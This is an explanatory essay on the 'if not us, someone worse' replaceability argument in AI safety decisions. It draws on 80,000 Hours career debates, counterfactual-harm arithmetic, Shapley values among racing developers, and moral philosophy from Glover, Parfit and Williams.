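# The "if not us, someone worse" argument in AI safety decisions

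## What the argument claims and where it came from

People use the "if not us, someone worse" argument to defend taking part in work they believe to be dangerous. They reason that the work will go ahead anyway, and that whoever takes their place will be less careful than they are. People have made the argument about banks, oil companies and arms factories. In AI, it comes up when someone who fears the technology is about to help build it.

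An engineer who thinks advanced AI could do catastrophic harm might get a job offer from a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The job involves capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer. She reasons that the lab will fill the job whatever she does, probably with someone who gives the risks no thought, so she had better accept. People who worry about AI do join frontier labs, though not always to do capabilities work. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, and published a long account of his reasoning.

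People worry about capabilities work largely because making AI models more capable sooner leaves researchers less time to improve safety methods and governments less time to write rules. Methods for making a system pursue what its developers intend, and for checking that it does, are still imperfect. Those who fear the worst expect that a system far more capable than people, with slightly wrong goals, would be very hard to correct or switch off. The work may also help people who want to use the models for attacks. Many people think these dangers are overstated, or that the advances in medicine and science are worth the risk, but they don't need the argument, because only someone who believes the work is harmful has to justify doing it.

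Whether the engineer's explanation is any good depends on counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the casualty, but damages the casualty's spine. The paramedics would have revived the casualty without the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the spinal injury, even though the bystander appears to have saved a life.

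In the engineer's case, the comparison depends on a substitute, meaning the person, company or state that would act in your place. The substitution chance is the probability that a substitute acts if you hold back. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing, with similar results, if you did not. The engineer is highly replaceable if the lab could hire someone equally good next week, but not if the post would stand empty for a year.

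The engineer has also treated two different claims as one. The no-difference claim is that holding back changes nothing, because an equivalent substitute would act. The worse-substitute claim is that holding back makes things worse, because the substitute would do more harm. The two claims cannot both be true of the same job, since a substitute who does more harm is not equivalent.

The two claims also need different evidence. The no-difference claim is mostly about hiring. To support it, the engineer would have to know that the lab has another candidate ready who would produce about as much, about as soon. To support the worse-substitute claim, she would have to know something about how the other candidate would behave, and whether the job leaves any room for that behaviour to matter. An engineer who speeds up training code to a manager's specification may never face a decision in which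 caution makes a difference.

The comparison also depends on skill. A lab usually offers a post first to the person it expects to get the most out of, so the careful engineer may well advance capabilities faster than the careless runner-up. In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) raise the possibility that in harmful jobs generally, you might be better at causing the harm than the next person.

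Even when true, the two claims don't support taking the job equally. If the engineer makes no difference to the harm, that removes an objection to the job, but she still needs a reason to take it. If her substitute would be worse, that is a reason in itself.

### How the idea entered career advice

Much of this vocabulary comes from 80,000 Hours, founded in 2012 and named after the number of hours in a typical career. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Replaceability was one of its first big ideas, and the stock example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job otherwise and saved many of the same patients. The example doesn't show how much smaller, and most of the later trouble came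 from people estimating this too confidently.

*Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post now marked as out of date, argued that conventionally ethical careers are so competitive that the runner-up will be almost as good as you. It concluded that, for most people, taking such a job makes "almost zero" difference.

Seb Farquhar applied the same reasoning to harmful work in 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*. His example was a graduate who thinks investment banking does damage but wants to enter it and give away half the salary. If the graduate declines, someone else gets the job. That person probably cares less about ethics and, going by the average for high spenders, gives well under one per cent of their spending to charity. Farquhar therefore used both claims, that the bank's harm would mostly happen anyway and that the graduate would behave a bit better than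 the alternative. He ends the post by insisting that some harm remains, and its sequel, 80,000 Hours' *Collective Action* (2012), denies in a footnote that the harm is "negligible" or "zero".

The sequel addresses the problem that if every altruistic graduate reasons like this, many of them will end up in an industry they all agree is harmful. Its reply is that graduates do not all choose at once. Later ones can see how many have already joined, and the case for following them weakens as the numbers grow, because the easy chances to make the industry less harmful have been taken. This reply works well enough for friends in one movement who can compare plans, but less well for people who cannot see, or do not trust, what the others are doing.

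The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest defence in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013, in print 2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie choosing between charity work and a lucrative career. As a charity worker, Sophie would save ten lives a week, but her slightly less efficient replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. As a donor, she is much harder to replace, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give little of the money away. Effective altruists call taking a lucrative job in order to donate "earning to give".

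MacAskill went further, arguing that it is often ethically better to fund good causes from a well-paid but "morally controversial" career than from a worse-paid innocuous one. By "controversial" he meant careers in petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of financial speculation. He excluded careers he called "reprehensible", such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp.

His examples cover both claims. Sophie, the petrochemical engineer, is mainly a no-difference case. If she turned down the job, someone else would take it and the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide, so her taking it leaves nobody worse off, and her donations leave some people better off. The trader who speculates on wheat can be a worse-substitute case. If she avoids the most damaging trades, which her replacement would have made, MacAskill thinks she has a reason to take the job even if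 it pays no more than a harmless one. If she does as much damage as her replacement would, only much larger donations could justify taking it. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

The paper also answers objections from harm and from integrity, but its weak point for this report is empirical. MacAskill infers that someone else would fill the job because people compete for lucrative jobs. In a footnote, he concedes that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than this, but he sets the complications aside as irrelevant to the philosophical point. They are still most of what a person deciding about an actual job has to work out.

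Critics soon objected. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, observed that some firms hire every applicant who is good enough rather than filling a fixed number of posts, as the trading firm Jane Street appeared to do. Joining such a firm displaces nobody, so someone who stays away leaves it with one fewer worker. Benjamin Todd, the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that the organisation had never told people their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero, only that it was typically less than it looked.

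A year before the retraction, 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, analysed the question using supply and demand. One more person willing to work in an industry lowers wages very slightly. Employers then hire a little more and some other workers leave, so on average the newcomer adds between zero and one job. Economists rarely have the data to measure this effect in a single industry, so O'Keeffe-O'Donovan offered informed but tentative guesses. They ranged from about zero for British barristers, whose training places are limited, to nearly one at a very specialised employer such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, with banking probably below a half. These guesses gave no support for assuming by default that a newcomer adds no jobs.

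### The 2015 retraction

On 27 July 2015 Todd published 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon argument was a good one, but now considered it less helpful for choosing between real jobs.

Todd had seen people misuse the argument in two ways. Some ignored the harm in a job they wanted because someone else would do it anyway. Others turned away from high-impact charities for the same reason. Both groups concluded that their effect would be "close to nothing", but the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that it would be "less than it appears". Even if replaceability halves your effect, half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

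People also can't easily find out whether the right figure is a half, a tenth or nine tenths. Todd gave three reasons. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, in which case you are not replaceable at all. You were presumably the top candidate, so you may do the job much better than the runner-up would have. And if you take the job, the runner-up does something else, with effects that are hard to trace.

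All three give the engineer with the lab offer reason for concern. If the lab cannot find anyone else, her acceptance adds an engineer to capabilities work. If she is by far the best candidate, she adds more to that work than the runner-up would. The runner-up may then take a job at a rival lab, so the field gains a worker even though only one person filled this post.

Todd conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view" in its early days. It had suggested that people need only compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and that their direct impact was "typically near zero". It had also used replaceability as "a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". This is hard to reconcile with Todd's reply to Kuhn, though the record is mixed. The "almost zero" in the early post referred to ethical careers, while the posts on banking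 kept saying that some harm remained. A reader of both could easily have missed that caveat.

Todd kept the distinction between what a person visibly does and what changes because of them. He also kept replaceability as an argument for earning to give, though a relatively weak one. The post ends with an apology for presenting the idea too simply and for being slow to correct it once the misuse was plain. He singled out the possibility that some people had been put off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He did not mention anyone who had taken a harmful job because of the argument.

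80,000 Hours later took a harder position on harmful jobs. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, co-written by MacAskill and first published in 2017, says that taking a career whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if someone else would otherwise do the job and the person taking it expects to do more good overall. In 2013 MacAskill had used Schindler as a test that any general objection to controversial careers had to pass, but the later article treats him as an exception for emergencies.

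Replaceability is still used in more modest ways. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, a chapter of its current career guide, estimates that an average British doctor saves about three lives over a career, partly because each new medical student takes a place that another would have filled. The estimate relies on the number of places being fixed and on a separate study of what extra doctors achieve. Few people who say "someone else would do it" about other jobs have comparable evidence.

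### Four decisions in AI

The career debate was about individuals applying for posts. In AI the substitute may be another applicant, but it may also be a rival company or a foreign state, and the argument recurs in four decisions:

- People deciding whether to join a frontier lab say that the post would otherwise go to someone who cares less about safety.
- Researchers deciding whether to publish or release capabilities work expect another team to put out much the same thing before long.
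- Critics of a relatively careful lab may hold their tongues for fear that weakening it would help a more reckless competitor.
- Companies and governments that think a race to build advanced AI is dangerous run it anyway, because they would rather win than leave the lead to a rival they trust less.

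## How to calculate what one participant changes

In all four decisions, someone has to compare the harm to expect if they take part with the harm to expect if they hold back. Four quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *h* is the harm if you act.
- *s* is the substitution chance.
- *g* is the harm if the substitute acts.
- *k* is the harm your acting adds by changing what other people do.

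If you act, the expected harm is *h* + *k*. If you hold back, it is *s* × *g*, because a substitute does harm *g* with probability *s*, and otherwise nobody does the work. Acting therefore lowers the expected harm only if *s* × *g* is greater than *h* + *k*.

Suppose the engineer with the lab offer would do 10 units of harm in the job, and her less careful substitute would do 15. She estimates a 60 per cent chance that the lab would find someone else, and assumes for now that her choice influences nobody, so *k* is zero. If she accepts, the expected harm is 10. If she declines, it is 0.6 × 15, which is 9. Her substitute would do more harm than she would, but the expected harm is still higher if she takes the job.

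The two options come out equal when the substitution chance is (*h* + *k*) ÷ *g*. Here that is 10 ÷ 15, so she would have to be more than 67 per cent sure that the lab would fill the post. If her acceptance also persuades a former classmate to go into capabilities work, adding 2 units of harm, the break-even chance rises to 12 ÷ 15, or 80 per cent.

The term *k* is easy to forget because the harm shows up in other people's decisions. In its 2015 retraction, 80,000 Hours mentioned that taking a harmful job may encourage others to do the same. But *k* can also be negative. If the engineer persuaded her colleagues to test their models more thoroughly, she would reduce the harm they do. Her substitute would also influence people, and those effects belong in *g*.

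The no-difference claim is that *s* is 1, *g* equals *h* and *k* is zero. If the substitute is exactly as harmful as the engineer but has a 60 per cent chance of turning up, she adds 4 units by accepting. The worse-substitute claim holds only if *g* exceeds *h* by enough to make up for the chance that no substitute turns up. With *k* at zero and a substitution chance of 90 per cent, the substitute has to be about 11 per cent more harmful than she is. At 50 per cent the substitute has to be twice as harmful, and at 20 per cent five times as harmful.

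There is usually more than one possible substitute, so *g* must be an average. The engineer's figure of 15 might come from a 40 per cent chance of someone much like her, who would do 10 units of harm, and a 20 per cent chance of someone reckless, who would do 25. The expected harm from declining is then 4 + 5, the same 9 as before. If she considers only the reckless candidate, she will get 0.6 × 25 = 15 and conclude that taking the job reduces harm.

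She can also get *h* wrong by dividing the lab's total harm by its headcount. In the podcast with Koehler and colleagues, Todd points out that an extra doctor in a country with 100,000 of them does much less good than the average doctor, because the others already treat the most urgent cases. An extra engineer at a very large lab may likewise add less than the average engineer. But an extra person at a small start-up may add more than the average, because each person can specialise more.

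### Delay, ability and the chain of replacements

The calculation so far assumes that the substitute would start work on the same day as the engineer. But labs take time to find people, and until the lab would have found a substitute, everything the engineer does counts as her impact. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* makes this point about useful jobs: if nobody else is available, your impact is roughly what it appears to be, at least until the employer could have recruited someone else. Its author once filled a policy job that might otherwise have stayed vacant for a couple of months.

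Suppose the engineer's job lasts two years and does its harm at an even rate. A substitute who arrives six months late works only 18 of the 24 months, and so does 11.25 units of harm rather than 15. This raises the break-even chance from 67 to 89 per cent. Even when an equivalent substitute is certain to come, a six-month delay reduces the harm by 2.5 units.

That assumes the harm stops at the end of the two years. If the substitute does the same work later, the lab reaches the same point six months behind schedule, and the value of the delay depends on what other people do with the time. For capabilities work, the delay could be most of what is at stake, since the main complaint against such work is that it makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. Six months might let a safety team finish a test it would otherwise have skipped. If nobody uses the time, or if another part of the project would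 have held up the lab anyway, the delay may be worth almost nothing.

The substitute may also be less able than the engineer. How much less depends on how ability varies among applicants. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) explores this with a spreadsheet model. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the top candidate is a modest setback. But some kinds of performance may be more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. The model uses a log-normal distribution for this case, and the gap widens as more people apply. A bigger pool contains more people nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional.

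80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Applicants probably differ less than the general population, because people who would be very bad at a job or are far too good for it seldom apply. Employers also misjudge applicants, and including these errors in the model shrank the expected gap between the apparent best and the apparent second best. When a lab fills ten posts at once, an applicant who declines is replaced by the eleventh-best. Under the log-normal model, the tenth and eleventh differ by only a twentieth as much as the first and second, so the replacement would nearly match an engineer who barely made the cut but not one at the top of the ten.

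Suppose the substitute does 50 per cent more harm than the engineer for the same amount of work, but gets only 80 per cent as much done. Then *g* is 12 instead of 15, and the break-even chance is 83 per cent. In the podcast, Todd says it "wouldn't be crazy" for a top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one. A substitute who did half the work would do 7.5 units of harm, so the engineer could not reduce the harm by accepting, even if a substitute were certain. Where harm comes from mistakes, the correction raises *g* instead, because a less able engineer may make more of them.

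These corrections are cumulative. If the substitute comes six months late and gets a tenth less done, *g* falls to about 10.1, and the engineer needs to be 99 per cent sure that someone will replace her.

The result also depends on what the substitute would otherwise be doing. If the runner-up leaves another job to take this one, someone else fills that job, leaving a third post open, and so on. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Todd called this chain the "Iteration Effect". He called the comparison with a single replacement, which overlooks the chain, the "Simple Analysis", and proposed a "Sophisticated Analysis" that counts the impact of each step.

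Counting the whole chain of replacements can change the answer a lot. MacAskill compared Sophie the charity worker with a single replacement, and so credited her with one life a week. Suppose instead that four charities have one post each, and that the five people who could fill them would save ten, nine, eight, seven and six lives a week. If the best of them takes a post, the four charities save 34 lives a week. Without her, the other four fill the posts and the charities save 30. She adds four lives a week, because the person she ultimately displaces is the fifth, who would have saved six. The same arithmetic applies to labs, where the runner-up for a job at one lab may strengthen a second, and the second lab's runner-up may strengthen a third.

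In the engineer's calculation, *g* has to include everything that changes when her substitute moves. If the runner-up would leave a capabilities job at a rival lab, where she does 8 units of harm and the lab could recover only half of her work, her move prevents 4 units of harm there. That lowers *g* from 15 to 11 and makes declining the job look better than it did. But if the runner-up would leave a safety team, where she prevents 5 units of harm and nobody would replace her, *g* rises to 20. Declining then leads to an expected 12 units of harm, and the engineer does less harm by accepting. The engineer may have no way of finding out which job the runner-up would leave.

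### What the labour market does with one more worker

Nobody can follow such a chain very far, but economists can estimate its average effect. The elasticity of supply, *e*ₛ, measures how strongly the number of people willing to do a job responds to a change in pay. The elasticity of demand, *e*d, measures how strongly the number of people employers want to hire responds to the same change. One more willing worker adds *e*d ÷ (*e*ₛ + *e*d) jobs on average. Kuhn used this fraction in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* to show that a newcomer is rarely fully replaceable.

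When workers and employers respond equally, the newcomer adds half a job. When workers respond three times as strongly as employers, because they can easily go elsewhere, she adds a quarter of a job, which corresponds to a substitution chance of 75 per cent. These fractions are averages. As 80,000 Hours explained in 2014, most employers may ignore one extra applicant, but occasionally an extra applicant leads an employer to hire more people. If a thousand newcomers lead to 250 extra jobs, each has added a quarter of a job on average.

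In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual figure at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs, which implies a substitution chance of 80 to 20 per cent. Todd has argued that a correction of this size is rarely the most important thing in choosing between useful careers, where other uncertainties are far larger than a factor of two. But the engineer is subtracting one harm from another of similar size, so the same uncertainty can reverse her answer. If *h* is 10 and *g* is 15, accepting adds 7 units of harm when the substitution chance is 20 per cent and removes 2 units when it is 80 per cent.

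A newcomer's effect may be partly offset even at a company that hires everyone above a certain standard, as Kuhn thought Jane Street did, and so turns nobody away to make room. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments that such a company must have set its standard somehow, and will probably raise it as its sector becomes more crowded and lower it as people leave. Over time, this offsets part of what each newcomer adds. In the podcast with Koehler and colleagues, Todd adds that a fast-growing organisation may take years to reach the point where such adjustments apply. Until then it hires as quickly as its managers can cope, so a newcomer does add a worker. At a frontier lab in that position, the engineer's substitution chance would be low for as long as most people stay in a job.

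*Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013), an earlier and more ambitious analysis, goes through a series of ways to think about taking a job, each meant to be less naive than the one before. The early steps are to count the direct consequences of the work, then to ignore them because a substitute would take the job, and then to account for the elasticities.

Each replacement in the chain shifts wages a little, and the sum of these effects is unpredictable. Christiano avoids this problem by comparing the whole economy before and after you join it. If the market uses its workers roughly efficiently both times, your arrival adds one worker's worth of whatever the economy rewards most at the margin, and it hardly matters which job you hold. On this view, the engineer has much the same effect whether she takes the lab job or a job at a bank, because other workers change jobs in response.

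That alone would be a very strong form of the no-difference claim, but Christiano adds that workers also differ in what they care about. When someone turns down a better-paid job on moral grounds, the labour force becomes very slightly less willing to do that kind of work, and slightly less of it gets done. The effect is tiny, but so is any one worker's effect on a large economy.

Christiano wasn't sure that the later steps were reasonable, and asked economists for help. Those steps fit frontier AI less well than they fit accountancy. The argument requires a large market in which many people could do either job, and Christiano notes that, without explicit trades between people, it breaks down if your values lead you to take jobs that nobody else would consider. The argument also assumes that lags even out over a long period, but if the harm is that a dangerous system arrives a year early,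 the engineer needs to know about the lag.

### When each of several developers would be enough

When the participant is a company rather than a job applicant, its substitutes may already be doing the same work. The harm can then be overdetermined, meaning that several actors would each be enough to cause it, so removing one barely changes its probability.

In an online argument about marginal risk (the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, such as rivals' models), a commenter gave a deliberately simplified example. Three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Any such system has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The first one built determines the outcome, because a safe system would prevent unsafe ones from following. The risk of catastrophe is therefore the chance that at least one developer builds the system,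 multiplied by 0.9.

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Risk added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The developers are identical, so each of the three can regard itself as the third. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped and the others carried on, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. In the formula, *h* is 89.28, the total risk with this developer taking part. Without it, the chance that at least one of the others builds the system is 96 per cent and the risk if that happens is 90 per cent, so the remaining risk is 0.96 × 90 = 86.4.

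The three developers' figures add up to 8.64 points, but the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. The other 80 or so points appear in nobody's calculation because each developer treats the other two as fixed. A developer is right to assume that the others will carry on if they really will. But each developer's figure measures only the effect of a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops without any agreement that others will. For an agreement between two developers to stop, the right figure is 17.28 points, the difference in risk between three developers continuing and one. For an agreement or a law that stops all three, it is 89.28 points.

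### Dividing the harm between them

Some people find it absurd that three developers could create a risk of 89 per cent while each accounts for under three percentage points of it, and would prefer a measure in which the developers' shares add up to the total. Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, recommends one in *Shapley values* (2019). The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how groups can share what they produce together. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining when participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

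In the three-developer example, each developer joins first in a third of the orders, adding 72 points. It joins second in another third, adding 14.4, and last in the remaining third, adding 2.88. The average is 29.76 points, a third of the total, as expected for three identical developers.

One of Sempere's examples is about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Suppose ten people each replicate the model and make it freely available. The total damage is 10 million units, and the first release is enough to cause all of it. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. Each person's Shapley value is a million units of damage.

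Participants' counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total benefit. In another example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If they both give to one project that needs $2,000, they produce 15 units of benefit, and each can claim all 15 because the project would have failed if either had not contributed. If each instead funded a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, they would produce 20 in total. Someone maximising their own counterfactual impact would choose the joint project, where they can claim 15 units instead of 10, even though it produces less overall. Sempere argues that people who maximised their Shapley values would end up funding the separate projects.

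That advice is useful to a group whose members will all follow it. It is less useful to Alice alone if Bob has committed his money to the shared project, because she would gain 10 units and lose 15 by leaving. A developer considering a unilateral pause is in a similar position. Pausing would lower the risk by 2.88 points, even if the developer's share is counted as 29.76.

The shares also depend on whom you count and how you group them. If two of the three developers merged but kept running both projects as before, they would count as one participant, and the independent developer's Shapley share would rise from 29.76 to 37.44 points, even though neither its behaviour nor the total risk had changed. Sempere considers a job worth 100 units with three equally qualified applicants who have nothing else to do. The employer gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two who aren't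 hired. If the job is harmful, this method assigns most of the harm to the lab that created it, which seems sensible, but it also assigns some to people who never worked there.

The Shapley value is better suited to working out each participant's share of responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start with 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and does so too. If blame is measured by how much each fisherman could have changed the outcome, each gets almost none, though the group is clearly to blame.

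Their solution is to work out the group's blame first, based on how much coordinating could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen carry little blame as a group if they share no language and cannot make a deal, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on limits. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. For the three developers, each one's share would depend on how hard it would be for them to stop together. It would be the full 29.76 points only if an agreement were easy to reach and would remove all the risk.

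They show that no other division satisfies a certain list of desirable properties, such as giving equal shares to equal participants. But someone who wanted different properties could choose a different measure. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) acknowledges that several measures exist and adopts the Shapley value because it is familiar and standard.

### Shared flaws and racing

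The example assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently. In practice they use similar methods, so a discovery that lets one of them build the system will probably help the others too. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that all three can build it and a 20 per cent chance that none can. The risk is then 72 per cent whether there are three developers or one, and a developer that stops alone does not change it. This correlation makes the no-difference claim more accurate for each developer, but together they are still responsible for all 72 percentage points.

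The claim is much weaker when the risks are small and independent. Suppose each of three developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through its own accident. The total risk is about 2.97 per cent, and each developer adds about 0.98 points, or about a third of the total. Two developers are very unlikely to both have accidents, so removing one developer removes nearly all the risk it brought. A developer who appeals to its rivals' risks therefore has to say what kind of risk it means. A flaw in a method that everyone uses may cause harm whichever developers take part, but one company's careless handling of its own systems adds to the total risk.

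Racing increases the risk that a developer adds by joining. The original figures set *k* to zero, which assumes that two developers would behave the same with or without a third. Suppose instead that the extra competition makes all three skimp on testing, which lowers the chance that the system is safe from 10 per cent to 5. The risk with three developers is then 0.992 × 95, or 94.24 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent if the third had stayed out. The third developer's entry adds 7.84 percentage points, of which 4.96 come from racing.

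The developers in these cases are equally careful, so none of them can make the worse-substitute claim, but a more careful developer could. Suppose the third developer's system would have a 30 per cent chance of being safe, the others' still have 10 per cent, and each of the three developers is equally likely to finish first. The third developer's entry then lowers the risk from 86.4 to about 82.7 per cent, because it may finish before a more dangerous rival. Being only slightly more careful would not be enough, because a third developer also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system. To break even, the third developer's system would need about a 19 per cent chance of being safe, nearly twice that of its rivals' systems.

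Even the developer at 30 per cent may do little to reduce the risk if its arrival makes the other two hurry. If their chance of building a safe system falls from 10 per cent to 5, the benefit shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.4. If their chance falls below about 4.4 per cent, the careful developer has raised the risk by joining.

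## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part in harm

Suppose the lab is certain to fill the post, and the engineer would do 10 units of harm in it while her substitute would do 15. Taking the job would reduce the harm done, but that settles whether she should take it only if the amount of harm is all that counts.

Many people think that whether an act is wrong depends on more than how much harm it adds. In a more violent case, a hitman is about to shoot a man. You can't stop him or warn the victim, but if you shoot first, you can collect the fee yourself. The victim dies at almost the same moment either way, so by that measure your shot adds almost no harm. Most people would still call it murder. Anyone who agrees, but thinks the engineer may take the job, has to explain how the two cases differ.

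### If only outcomes count

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, works out how consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their outcomes, should respond to the argument. He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover sees that the same reasoning could excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber, since somebody will always be willing to do it.

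Glover thought the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", fails. A fair version has to include the circumstances, and would be "What if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The answer is the same as for one scientist acting alone. Ignoring what other people will do can also be disastrous. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did so might be destroyed by rivals that kept their weapons.

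He found the argument from side effects more convincing. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research instead. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to deceive people for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

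But Glover conceded that side effects would not always be reason enough to refuse. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do no net harm by taking the job. In such cases, Glover thought we should accept the argument. He added that it would sometimes be better not to publicise this, and discussed the worry that most people do not reason very subtly and tend to favour their own interests. Forty years later, Todd reported that people had misused the career version of the argument in much this way.

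Glover did not extend the excuse to people whose contribution is merely small. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, so that no villager could notice what any one bandit has taken. The villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a lab with a thousand staff can't excuse herself by saying that her part is too small to notice, and has to show that someone would replace her.

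If she can show that, and her substitute would be worse, a consequentialist will tell her to take the job. A consistent consequentialist also has to accept that shooting the hitman's target could be permissible if it had no bad side effects and the hitman was certain to succeed. But you could hardly ever be certain that he would succeed, and if he might miss, your shot may kill a man who would have lived.

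### Harming people as part of a group

Derek Parfit tried to avoid this conclusion while still judging acts by their effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man makes a difference, so if we consider each act separately, neither acts wrongly. Parfit found this absurd and proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

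He then needed a rule for who belongs to the group. Parfit would also have survived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. His rule is that the group consists of the fewest people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Two further cases show how the rule works. In both, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. In the first, Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect, and would have done so even without the poison. Parfit would have lived only if both X and Y had held back, so both act wrongly. In the second, Y can save someone else's life by doing something that will also kill Parfit at once, and does it only because Parfit is already about to die. X is therefore the only murderer, and Y does the right thing.

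By this rule, you act wrongly if you shoot the hitman's target for a fee you would have taken even without the hitman there. The engineer can examine her own motives similarly by asking whether she would still accept the post if she knew it would otherwise stay empty. If she would, she belongs to the group that does the harm. If she would accept only to keep out someone worse, she is more like the Y who saves a life, provided her acceptance actually prevents harm.

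However, Parfit's rule seems to excuse too many people. Suppose a client paid both gunmen, and neither would have fired without the money. The smallest group that could have prevented the death is then the client alone, so the rule excuses both gunmen. It would likewise excuse every engineer at a lab whose directors could have cancelled the project.

In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) abandoned the appeal to groups, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the effects of individual acts were enough, as long as we separate what makes an outcome worse from what deserves blame. If neither gunman knows about the other, each is to blame for trying to kill a man who, as far as that gunman knows, would otherwise live. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If each merely expects the other to fire, holding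 back might save the victim and can't make things worse.

That leaves people who are certain that the harm will happen anyway and have done nothing to encourage others to take part. A member of a firing squad might be in that position, but few engineers are. They can't be sure that the lab would replace them, and some join partly because their friends did, so an engineer who joins may encourage others.

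### Complicity and the duty not to harm

Other philosophers hold that you can be responsible for a death without making it any more likely. *Who is responsible*, an essay hosted by Indiana University's philosophy department, defends this view with the case of two assassins who agree to shoot their victim at the same time. Each is part of the total cause, and each is fully responsible. If killers were excused because their victim would have died anyway, criminals could escape blame for any crime by recruiting one more person than they needed. By the same reasoning, a lab could excuse its engineers by keeping a list of candidates to replace them.

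This view makes complicity depend on what a person contributes, so whether someone else would have done the same work is irrelevant. It also spreads responsibility very widely, because the lab's cleaners and electricity suppliers contribute to its work too. Few people would hold them fully responsible for what the lab builds, so anyone who argues from complicity has to say which contributions make someone complicit.

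*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter that argues against Parfit's appeal to groups, holds that when someone's act makes no difference, their intentions determine whether they act wrongly. Intentions also affect whether the person is liable to be punished or to pay compensation. A rival who shoots the hitman's target for money intends the death, but the engineer does not intend a catastrophe. This view also distinguishes an engineer who takes the job to make the work safer from one who wants the salary, even if both would write the same code.

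A related objection is that each of us has a duty not to harm others, and somebody else's readiness to break it does not release us. The hitman's target can still demand that you not shoot him. People who make this objection usually believe that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a killing. Glover doubted that this distinction mattered morally. Bernard Williams thought it did, but found it too unclear to settle the hardest cases.

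### George, Jim and integrity

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart, Williams (1973) gives the best-known example of the worse-substitute claim. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary with no scruples, who will probably push the research along with greater zeal. The older chemist is offering George the job partly because this other man alarms him.

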